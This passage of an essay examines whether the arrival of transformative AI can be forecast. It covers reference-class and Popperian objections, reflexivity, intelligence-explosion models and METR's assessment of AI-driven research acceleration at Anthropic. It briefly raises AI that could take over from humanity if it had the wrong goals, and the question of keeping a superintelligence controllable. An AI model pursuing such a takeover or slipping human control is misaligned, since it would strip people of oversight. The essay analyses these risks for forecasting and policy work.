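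A person can justifiably say that nothing can be learned about the question only if their range runs from 0% to 100%. Very few people who decline to give a number believe that nothing can be learned, and most would refuse to sell the ticket for a dollar or buy it for $99. Even with the full range, every probability function in the set assigns transformative AI at least as high a probability by 2035 as by 2030.

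A probability can always be given, in the sense that anyone can be made to state the odds at which they would bet. But the evidence may not favour that probability over nearby ones, and for 2035 it is doubtful that it favours 40% over 30%. The width of the defensible range depends on what people know about AI, which no theory of belief can supply.

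## Arguments that the course of AI cannot be predicted

Someone who calls AI unpredictable may mean that it has no precedent, that nobody can foresee discoveries, that forecasts alter the events they describe, that "AGI" is too vague to predict, or that the most important developments are ones nobody has imagined. These are separate arguments, and they apply to different predictions. For example, an argument that nobody can predict life after superintelligence can be right without giving any reason to doubt a forecast of next year's models.

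### No similar cases

The argument from lack of precedent goes like this:

1. A probability deserves trust only if it comes from the frequency of similar past events, from a well-tested theory, or from a forecaster who has done well on similar questions.
2. Transformative AI has never arrived before, no tested theory gives its date, and nobody has a record of predicting such things.
3. Therefore no probability for its arrival deserves trust.

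Statisticians call the set of similar past events a *reference class*. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give a careful version of the argument, applied to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rather than to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with inductive estimates, which come from past frequencies. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is accurate enough for the business. It is much less obvious which past cases to use when estimating the chance of Greece leaving the euro. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock says one could compare it with failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. To estimate the chance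 of extinction by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deductive estimates come from a model of how something works. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having observed one. They extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts, and they use physics to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

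Forecasters are left with subjective judgment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3%, while the median *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds.

Past records also cannot show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. The better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of being ahead under a common logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the rule that penalises the squared gap between forecast and outcome. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare catastrophes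 for a whole career without anyone being able to tell from the scores.

This last problem mostly disappears when the question is about dates, because the disputed probabilities are not tiny. Suppose some events each have a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 50%. Under the squared-gap rule, the better forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead after roughly 60 questions. That assumes the questions are independent, which AI milestones are not, since a good year for AI brings many of them forward together. But asking 60 or even several hundred questions is feasible.

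Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider forecasting milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, "more achievable and meaningful". They accept that success with some milestones is evidence about others. But forecasters can also do badly on such questions. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, and AI won it. That result makes it harder to accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts.

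The lack of a reference class is only partly a problem for predicting when transformative AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that uniqueness is a matter of degree, as Knight said before them. Nothing quite like transformative AI has happened, but parts of the process have precedents, including the growth of computing power and the spread of new machines through an economy. Forecasters still need judgment to combine these parts, and sensible forecasters may combine them differently.

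Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess is not such a reason. They don't object to companies or other private decision-makers using the same forecasts. A reader commented under their essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, which is also a judgment of probability made without a reference class.

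The argument establishes that nobody can calculate the probability of transformative AI as an insurer would, from how often similar events have happened. It is a strong argument against estimates of the probability of extinction, and anyone who quotes such an estimate should be ready to defend the reasoning behind it. But a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2035 could still be better supported than a 1% or 99% chance.

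### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought there was a logical obstacle to predicting history. His 1957 argument, which Vaden Masrani quotes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, begins with these three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
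3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there could be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics. He was arguing against *historicism*, the belief that history follows laws or patterns that people can use to predict its course. Marxism was his main example.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper's short reason for it was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state the content of a future discovery would already have made it. He also worked out a formal proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, its conclusion is that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population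 growth would cause mass starvation but could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

Masrani uses Popper's arguments against forecasts of superintelligence. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that climate scientists also make long-range predictions, and that predicting AI is harder but not different in kind. Masrani replies that climate predictions rest on physical laws, which hold always and everywhere, while AI forecasts rest on trends, which stop. For example, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

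The contrast is less sharp than Masrani suggests. The temperature in 2100 will depend on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which depends in turn on energy technology that nobody has invented yet. Climate scientists therefore make separate projections for different levels of emissions. Popper did not object to predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". He said his argument ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge might influence them.

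A better reply is that we can estimate when a discovery is likely to come without knowing what it will be. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when they were proposed and resolved. The times fit an exponential curve on which half of all conjectures remain open after 117 years, though AI Impacts warns of biases; for example, people may remember an old conjecture better if someone solved it. Someone with no idea how a proof will go can still calculate from this curve that an open conjecture has a chance of 1 − 2^(−10/117), or about 6%, of being resolved within the next ten years.

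In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem dating from 1939 (Roytburg 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). One such result would not be very surprising, because the curve implies that about 40% of conjectures are resolved within 87 years. But the headline described it as "yet another" old problem for AI, and a quick succession of results from a new method is a reason to distrust the curve. The 117-year half-life comes from a period when people did the mathematics. Popper warned that a trend may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. In this case the change was itself an advance in knowledge, since people had learned how to build AI that can do mathematics.

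The timing of a scientific advance is not always easier to predict than its content. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six AI models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They scored the models mainly on advances made after each model's training data ended. The best model, GPT-5.4, picked the right method out of four options 79% of the time, against 25% for guessing. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, all six models did about as well as a coin toss, and worse than always answering no. The models also tended to predict dates that were too late. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid drugs in mice that came out in December 2025.

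The models did better on the content of discoveries than on their timing, which seems to be the opposite of what Popper's argument implies. But they only had to recognise the right idea among four options, which is much easier than coming up with it. When the models had to propose their own methods, GPT-5.4's proposals averaged only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched what the scientists had done. The test of dates was also harsher than it looks. Every advance in it had happened by March 2026, so a model's prediction could be many years too late but hardly ever many years too early.

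Predicting one narrow finding is also different from predicting the general pace of a field. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on processes whose exact state at a later time can be learned only by following every step. They found that they could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these processes while ignoring the small-scale details.

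Popper's argument shows almost conclusively that the content of discoveries cannot be predicted. Nobody can describe in advance an algorithm that no one has found, the medicines and weapons that a superintelligence would invent, or the social changes that depend on those details. The argument is weaker against forecasts that give a probability for when transformative AI will arrive, because it shows only that past rates of progress can mislead when new knowledge changes the rate.

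### Forecasts that change the future

Forecasts of AI, unlike forecasts of when Halley's comet will return, affect what they predict, because investors, researchers and governments act on them. Social scientists call this feedback *reflexivity*. If these actions help determine when transformative AI arrives, publishing a forecast can make it false. Proponents of this argument conclude that no published forecast can be reliable.

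McDonough's example is Karl Marx, who predicted that capitalism's internal faults would destroy it. Capitalists could also read Marx, and had good reason to correct those faults. Forecasts about AI could make the predicted outcome either more or less likely. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, but also make regulation seem urgent to governments. Pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment.

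Reflexivity can also make the future easier to predict. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, began as an observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. Chip companies then adopted it as a plan. The US industry association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies and governments coordinated research and investment around it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind unless it kept up with the curve.

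A published forecast can be correct even if it changes people's behavior, provided it accounts for their reaction. Let *p* be the published probability that transformative AI arrives by 2035, and *f*(*p*) the probability once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*. If high forecasts alarm governments into slowing AI down, *f*(*p*) might be 0.6 − 0.5*p*. Publishing 60% would then reduce the chance to 30%, but publishing 40% would leave it at 40%. If high forecasts instead attract investment, *f*(*p*) might be 0.2 + 0.5*p*, and the correct forecast would again be 40%.

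If the reaction has no sudden jumps, at least one such number always exists. But suppose governments will ban large AI projects if the forecast exceeds 50% and do nothing otherwise, and that the chance is 10% with a ban and 70% without one. Every forecast up to 50% is too low, and every forecast above 50% is too high, so no published number can be right. Real governments don't respond so mechanically to one forecast. The more practical difficulty is that nobody knows what *f* is.

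A deliberate slowdown raises a further problem, because it is a choice. Outsiders can estimate how likely a government is to choose it, as they do with elections and wars, but the government can't use that estimate to make the decision. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares this to a large asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone is confident that people would deflect it, the probability of extinction is close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection for that reason.

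The remedy is to make forecasts conditional on policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 if governments do not intervene, and a 20% chance if the United States and China agree to limit computing power. If the chance of an agreement is 30%, the weighted average is 41%. Officials deciding whether to negotiate need the two separate figures, though a student choosing a career can use the average.

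Conditional forecasts also have weaknesses. Governments might agree to limits only after AI had advanced alarmingly fast, so an agreement could be a sign that transformative AI was close even if the agreement delayed it. Forecasters therefore have to estimate what an agreement would cause, which is harder than estimating what usually accompanies one. And only one of the two conditions will come true, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

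Reflexivity is a good reason to distrust a single unconditional date for transformative AI, especially a distant one, because people have more time to respond to the forecast. The argument is much weaker for the next year or two, since many of the relevant investments are already under way. It gives no reason to think that forecasters cannot estimate conditional probabilities.

### Whether AGI is a definite event

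Another argument is that there may be no date of AGI's arrival to predict. A prediction needs an event that people could recognise if it happened. AI's abilities are so uneven, and researchers agree so little on what counts as evidence of intelligence, that "AGI" may not refer to any such event.

Researchers call the unevenness of AI abilities a *jagged frontier*. A system might write software like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system better than people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. They reply that the concept of AGI is still coherent if it means matching human experts at *every* task, in which case AGI arrives when a system gains the last ability it lacks.

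That definition makes the event clear, but the forecast then depends heavily on whether the abilities arrive together. Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, each with an 80% chance of arriving by 2035. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If a single breakthrough would deliver them all, it is 80%. Two forecasters who agree on the odds for each ability could therefore differ by 69 percentage points on the odds of AGI.

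Narrow definitions have the opposite problem, because they can produce forecasts that are sound but of little use. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a question on the forecasting website Metaculus that was nominally about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but actually about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. More than 1,300 forecasters had together put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but they thought governments could learn very little from an exam result, not even whether AI would replace workers.

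Sarma and colleagues also consider a deeper worry, taken from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn described an early, *pre-paradigmatic* stage of a science, when practitioners share no standards for which questions to ask or what counts as evidence. If AI forecasting is at this stage, more data may not settle its disputes. The reaction to METR's report on Anthropic fits this description. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that superintelligence was much closer, while Tadepalli largely accepted the findings but did not draw that conclusion.

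But people who disagree beforehand about what the evidence means can still agree on the outcome. If AI has put half the workforce permanently out of work by 2035, people will be able to recognise that without a theory of intelligence. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise forecasters to say exactly what they are predicting and to track several abilities instead of one threshold. Kuhn's point explains why forecasters fail to converge and is a reason to be modest about any favoured model, but it doesn't make the event itself indefinite.

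In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord (2026) defends vague concepts with a story about hikers. They see a mountain rising through the clouds and talk about what it will be like to climb into a cloud and then look down on it from above. Hours later a faint haze appears, and visibility gradually falls to eight metres before it begins to improve. Nobody can say exactly when they entered or left the cloud, but at some point they were clearly inside it, and later they were clearly above it. The concepts were also useful, because they led the hikers to rope themselves together for the cloud and bring cameras for the view.

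Ord, a philosopher, compares AGI to a cloud and superintelligence to the air above it, and concedes that such concepts become less useful close up. He says AGI is "already getting a bit misty", and an article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best AI already qualified as AGI. For planning, he prefers to ask when AI will bring civilisation-scale changes. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Even these changes might happen years apart.

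Vagueness about what counts as AGI matters more for narrow forecasts than for wide ones. If people would argue for three years about whether the threshold had passed, that would add little uncertainty to a forecast of 2028 to 2060, but it could exceed the difference between forecasts of 2027 and 2029. The objection is therefore serious for anyone who predicts a specific near-term year for AGI, but weak against forecasts of large, visible changes.

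### Ideas nobody has had, and evidence nobody has released

The last argument is that long-range forecasts will leave out much of what turns out to be important. Over long periods, ideas no one had thought of often matter most, and forecasters can give probabilities only to outcomes they can describe.

Ngo's example of the person in 1823 who never thinks of computer science is a good one. The British government began paying Charles Babbage to build a mechanical calculator that year, but foreseeing where that would lead would have taken an extraordinary imagination. Ngo also gives a subtler example of a badly posed question than the weight of phlogiston. A person a century ago might have asked whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years. If people have by then merged with AIs or live as software, neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer. Similarly, asking who will own the leading AI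 company in 2060 assumes there will still be companies and owners.

The person in 1823 could still have reasoned usefully about whether physics would be the fastest-moving science. Two centuries would probably produce several new sciences, and one of them might well outpace physics, so the person could have leaned towards "no" and been right. But without knowing what the new science would be, they could not have trained anyone in it or invested in it. Allowing for the unknown can improve the answer to a yes-or-no question without helping much with preparation.

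Predicting when an AI capability will arrive is closer to the yes-or-no question, because the possible answers are already known: any given year, or "never". Unforeseen ideas can bring the date forward and unforeseen obstacles can delay it, but they don't add new possible answers. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models and no transformers, the type of neural network those models depend on. A forecaster at that time could not have named the transformer, but could have given odds on when a computer would write a passable essay, allowing for methods not yet invented.

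People can also make the list of outcomes longer. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. To reduce the number that remain unimagined, they want teams to write detailed scenarios and insurers to estimate the probability and cost of each, and to repeat the process. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner and wind direction. The method should work best for harms that, like that bomb, combine familiar things in new ways. It would have been little use for foreseeing computer science from Babbage's calculator. There is also no way to measure how much a team has failed to imagine.

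Some ignorance about AI is more ordinary, because somebody already has the answer. How much AI is speeding up AI research is one of the most important facts for any forecast. Sarma and colleagues say that AI companies own the most informative data on this, such as productivity figures and records of code changes. They suggest that companies could share such data with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. METR got access to internal data for its November report, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

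An outsider's probability estimate may range from 20% to 60% partly because companies keep information secret. A disclosure law could narrow that range, but it could not reveal ideas that nobody has had yet. Some disagreement would also remain, since even people with the same data differ widely.

The argument from unforeseen ideas is therefore very strong against detailed predictions of the world after superintelligence, but fairly weak against assigning probabilities to dates. It has no force when the missing evidence already exists on a company's servers.

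### Which parts of the trajectory the arguments reach

| Argument | Strong against | Weak against |
|---|---|---|
| No similar cases | Precise odds of extinction | Milestones that resolve often enough to score |
| Popper on knowledge | The content of discoveries, and effects that depend on it | Probabilities for when a discovery will come |
| Reflexivity | Distant dates that ignore policy | The next year or two, and forecasts conditional on policy |
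| Vague concepts | A named year for AGI in the near future | Large, visible changes in work or growth |
| Unforeseen ideas | Institutions and daily life after superintelligence | Yes-or-no questions and dates |

Some of these five arguments overlap. Popper's argument and the argument from unforeseen ideas both depend on the fact that nobody can describe an idea before someone has it, so accepting one means accepting most of the other. Together they make a strong case that the later consequences of AI, which depend on inventions and on how people respond to them, cannot be predicted in detail.

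Each of these arguments gives some reason to widen the range of dates in a forecast of transformative AI, but none shows that all dates are equally credible. They also don't justify assuming that little will change. A government that declares AI unpredictable and then plans for 2035 to look like 2026 has made a forecast, which needs evidence as much as any other.

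## Singularity scenarios and why small differences matter so much

Most people who expect 2035 to look nothing like 2026 think AI will take over the work of improving AI, with each improvement making the next one come sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

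Good's intelligence explosion also requires gains that hold up from one machine to the next and keep coming quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one only 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA symposium. He expected people to be able to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because it was a point where "our old models must be discarded". He thought science fiction writers had felt this first, as their careful extrapolations kept leading to something unknowable,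 and sooner than they used to.

The word "singularity" has therefore come to mean both runaway growth and a limit to foresight, and either can occur without the other. Bacteria in fresh broth multiply explosively, but a biologist can predict their number hour by hour until the food runs out. AI could also surpass human ability gradually, over fifty years, and people could still be unable to predict what it would invent. So evidence that AI progress is speeding up doesn't show that prediction has become impossible, and an argument against runaway growth doesn't make life after superintelligence any easier to predict.

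Even Vinge's limit allows some predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, gives the example of a chess novice watching a grandmaster. The novice can't predict the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster, but can safely predict who will win. That prediction relies on knowing what the grandmaster is trying to do, and nobody yet knows what a superintelligence would try to do.

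The best-known recent singularity scenario is *AI 2027*. In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project explains its central feedback loop, in which more capable AIs do research faster, which makes AIs more capable again. In the scenario, AI is already making software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. Over about a year, during 2027, the loop takes AI from automating coding to superintelligence, and in 2028 robots start building more robots. Lifland says many of the details are unlikely, as they would be in any story so detailed. He and his co-authors were trying to get the broad course of events right, which depends on how strong the loop is.

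### The feedback equation

Let A stand for AI capability, measured by how much research work a company's AI can do. Its growth rate is the proportion by which it rises per year. As A increases, AI gives more help with research, which raises the growth rate, but researchers also use up the easy ideas, which lowers it. Suppose the help multiplies the growth rate by A^a and the growing difficulty divides it by A^d. The net effect is to multiply it by A^(a − d). Write g for a − d, and choose units in which A and the growth rate both start at 1. The growth rate is then A^g, and the speed at which capability rises is the growth rate times A:

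dA/dt = A × A^g = A^(1+g)

If g is positive, AI's help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A tenfold rise in capability raises the growth rate by 58% when g = 0.2 and lowers it by 37% when g = −0.2. Capability after *t* years is A = (1 − g*t*)^(−1/g), or e^*t* when g is zero.

| Time | A if g = 0.2 | A if g = 0 | A if g = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
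| 1 year | 3.05 | 2.72 | 2.49 |
| 2 years | 12.9 | 7.39 | 5.38 |
| 3 years | 97.7 | 20.1 | 10.5 |
| 4 years | 3,125 | 54.6 | 18.9 |
| 5 years | infinite | 148 | 32 |

With g = 0.2, the first doubling takes 7.8 months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years, much as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. With g = 0, every doubling takes 8.3 months. With g = −0.2, the first takes 8.9 months and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before.

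After one year, the highest value is only 23% above the lowest, but after four years it is 165 times as high. Nobody can measure AI capability to within 23%, and researchers don't agree on the unit, so a year of data would barely separate the three cases. As Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can become dramatic differences in when or how things happen.

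Forecasting gets even harder if the starting growth rate is also uncertain. Someone who measures A at 3.05 after a year could explain it by g = 0.2, or by no feedback and a starting growth rate 12% higher than expected. The first explanation gives a capability of 3,125 after four years, while the second gives 87. To tell them apart, an analyst must detect a change in the growth rate over time, which takes more data and greater precision than measuring the rate itself.

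The equation must stop applying at some point before year five, because nothing real becomes infinite. AI runs on chips that take energy and materials to make, and signals inside a computer can't travel faster than light. The infinity is a sign that the model leaves something out. Growth could still be explosive for a while, as the earlier part of the curve shows, and then level off, as it does for the bacteria. It matters whether the ceiling is just above human ability or far beyond it, but we can't work that out from the equation.

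The value of g also matters more the further away the milestone is. A tenfold rise in capability takes 1.8 years with g = 0.2, 2.3 years with g = 0 and 2.9 years with g = −0.2. For a thousandfold rise, the figures are 3.7, 6.9 and 14.9 years. Forecasters who disagree about g within this range can still agree on the date of transformative AI to within about a year if it requires a tenfold improvement on today's systems, but their dates can differ by more than a decade if it requires a thousandfold improvement. A forecaster whose imprecise credence about g runs from −0.2 to 0.2 can therefore make a fairly precise forecast for next year but can say very little about the year after superintelligence.

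The equation also assumes that g stays constant, which it probably won't. Feedback could be weak while AI only helps with coding and become strong once AI can choose which experiments to run. It could also fade as researchers run out of good ideas.

### What the takeoff models add

Researchers who model the *takeoff*, meaning the progress from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence, break g into parts they can try to estimate. Tom Davidson built one of the first detailed models of this kind, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes alongside the group's own. Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more *effective compute* it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of the tasks to AI that can do all of them. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the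 software, so better algorithms increase it just as more chips do.

In Davidson's model, AI that can do more of the tasks adds to the total research effort, which improves the software, though each improvement takes more effort than the last. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do still more of the tasks. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with updated inputs the model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

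Davidson and Tom Houlden later studied a narrower case in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort. If that number is more than one, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last, as it does when g is positive. If it is less than one, progress slows down. They estimate the number from past improvements in software, and their range runs from well below one to well above it, so the historical data don't determine even the sign of g.

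The AI Futures Model has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The modellers estimate when this will happen by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and guessing how long those tasks must be before AI can replace the coding staff. In the second, AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researchers' taste and can replace all human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself without them until it nears the limits of intelligence.

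Research taste matters so much in this model because experiments need computing power. Once AI can write code very quickly, a company can prepare far more experiments than it has chips to run, so even faster coding adds little. Better taste still helps, because the company learns more from each experiment. Whether taste alone can produce an explosion depends on how quickly useful ideas become harder to find and how quickly taste improves as research continues. If taste improves fast enough, the doublings speed up without any extra chips. This is the same contest as between *a* and *d* in the equation.

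Some simulations go from full automation of AI research to superintelligence in months. In others, the acceleration dies out, and further progress requires more computing power. The AI Futures Project admits that only some of the inputs come from data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 43% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than three years, which he raised to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. Kokotajlo says in the same document that he trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on timelines, and that he doesn't trust it much on timelines.

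These models are useful because they show which guesses matter. They turn a vague dispute about whether an explosion is plausible into a dispute about a few rates, which researchers could in principle measure. But running thousands of simulations doesn't make a guess about research taste better founded, and the spread of results reflects the spread the modellers chose for their inputs. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to challenge the core assumptions of takeoff models and keep comparing predictions with outcomes, as people already do with climate and economic models.

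### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Outsiders had very little evidence of how strong the loop was inside an AI company until November 2026, when METR published the assessment that changed many forecasts. Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with about 15 employees, but METR did not test the models itself.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team accepted the estimate that the pace of progress had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and compares the pace in October 2026 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

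Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, the score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

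A speed-up of 1.1 would be hard to notice, while one of 2.9 would be extraordinary, so the benchmark data alone support a much weaker conclusion than "twice as fast". METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say which depended on redacted evidence, but readers still have to take its judgment on trust, an arrangement METR considered far from ideal.

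The delay in publishing such evidence also matters. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version, which METR read, the company added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. An outsider who carefully modelled the takeoff in September would have started from the public statement.

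METR subjectively estimates AI's share of the acceleration in October 2026 at roughly 80%, but Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the figure. Other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. The evaluators confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration.

A single doubling of the growth rate differs from a positive g, which makes the growth rate keep rising. Suppose AI doubles the growth rate once, with no further feedback. In the equation's units, A is then e^(2*t*), which reaches 2,981 after four years, almost the same as the 3,125 that comes from g = 0.2 with no initial speed-up. The doubling is therefore very important even without feedback. But a year later, A is about 22,000 with the single doubling and infinite with the feedback. Forecasting beyond the next few years requires knowing whether the growth rate will keep rising.

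METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) repeats this finding but notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't check what METR looked for.

Forecasts that start from the same speed-up can still differ. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the dates later, because in those runs AI's contribution grew more slowly over the six months than in a typical run. A simple extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, while extrapolating how much faster employees say they work gave mid-2028. These dates span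 more than a year, which is long compared with the time remaining.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

If AI caused Anthropic's progress to speed up, more capable AI should speed it up further. If the cause was a new training method or extra chips, there is much less reason to expect the pace to keep rising.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, defends the larger role for AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Overall capability depends on both training compute and software, so if training compute grows at its usual rate, software must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress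 is proportional to the square root of each. Making software progress two to three times as fast through labour alone then requires four to nine times as much labour.

That range covers only the start of the acceleration. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI must keep giving researchers more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up might be around ten times after several months. Each researcher would then do everything ten times as fast, which would help far more than giving each one nine colleagues. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own figure, which she stresses is very uncertain.

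Tadepalli disputes both halves of this calculation. He notes that METR ruled out training compute but not the computing power researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will give them more chips to test ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling the computing power for experiments would speed up software progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, and overall capability progress by a factor of about 1.24. Once Tadepalli allows for a plausible increase in this computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

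Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, since there are no public figures for how the company divided its chips. One could also object that AI still caused the acceleration indirectly, by making extra experiments worth paying for. But which input grew matters a great deal for the feedback loop. Better software can run on every chip the company owns at no extra cost. Extra experiments need chips that the company must buy or take from other uses, and it can't keep doubling the share of its chips that goes to experiments.

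Tadepalli also objects that the self-reports are implausible. Staff reported a speed-up of 12 times, but he thinks Anthropic's researchers would reject the implications of even a sevenfold speed-up. In Greenblatt's model, a company would have to lose 91% of its computing power to cancel out a sevenfold speed-up, because 7^(0.55/0.45) is about 11 and the company would be left with one eleventh of its computing power. A sevenfold speed-up would also imply that the company would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI.

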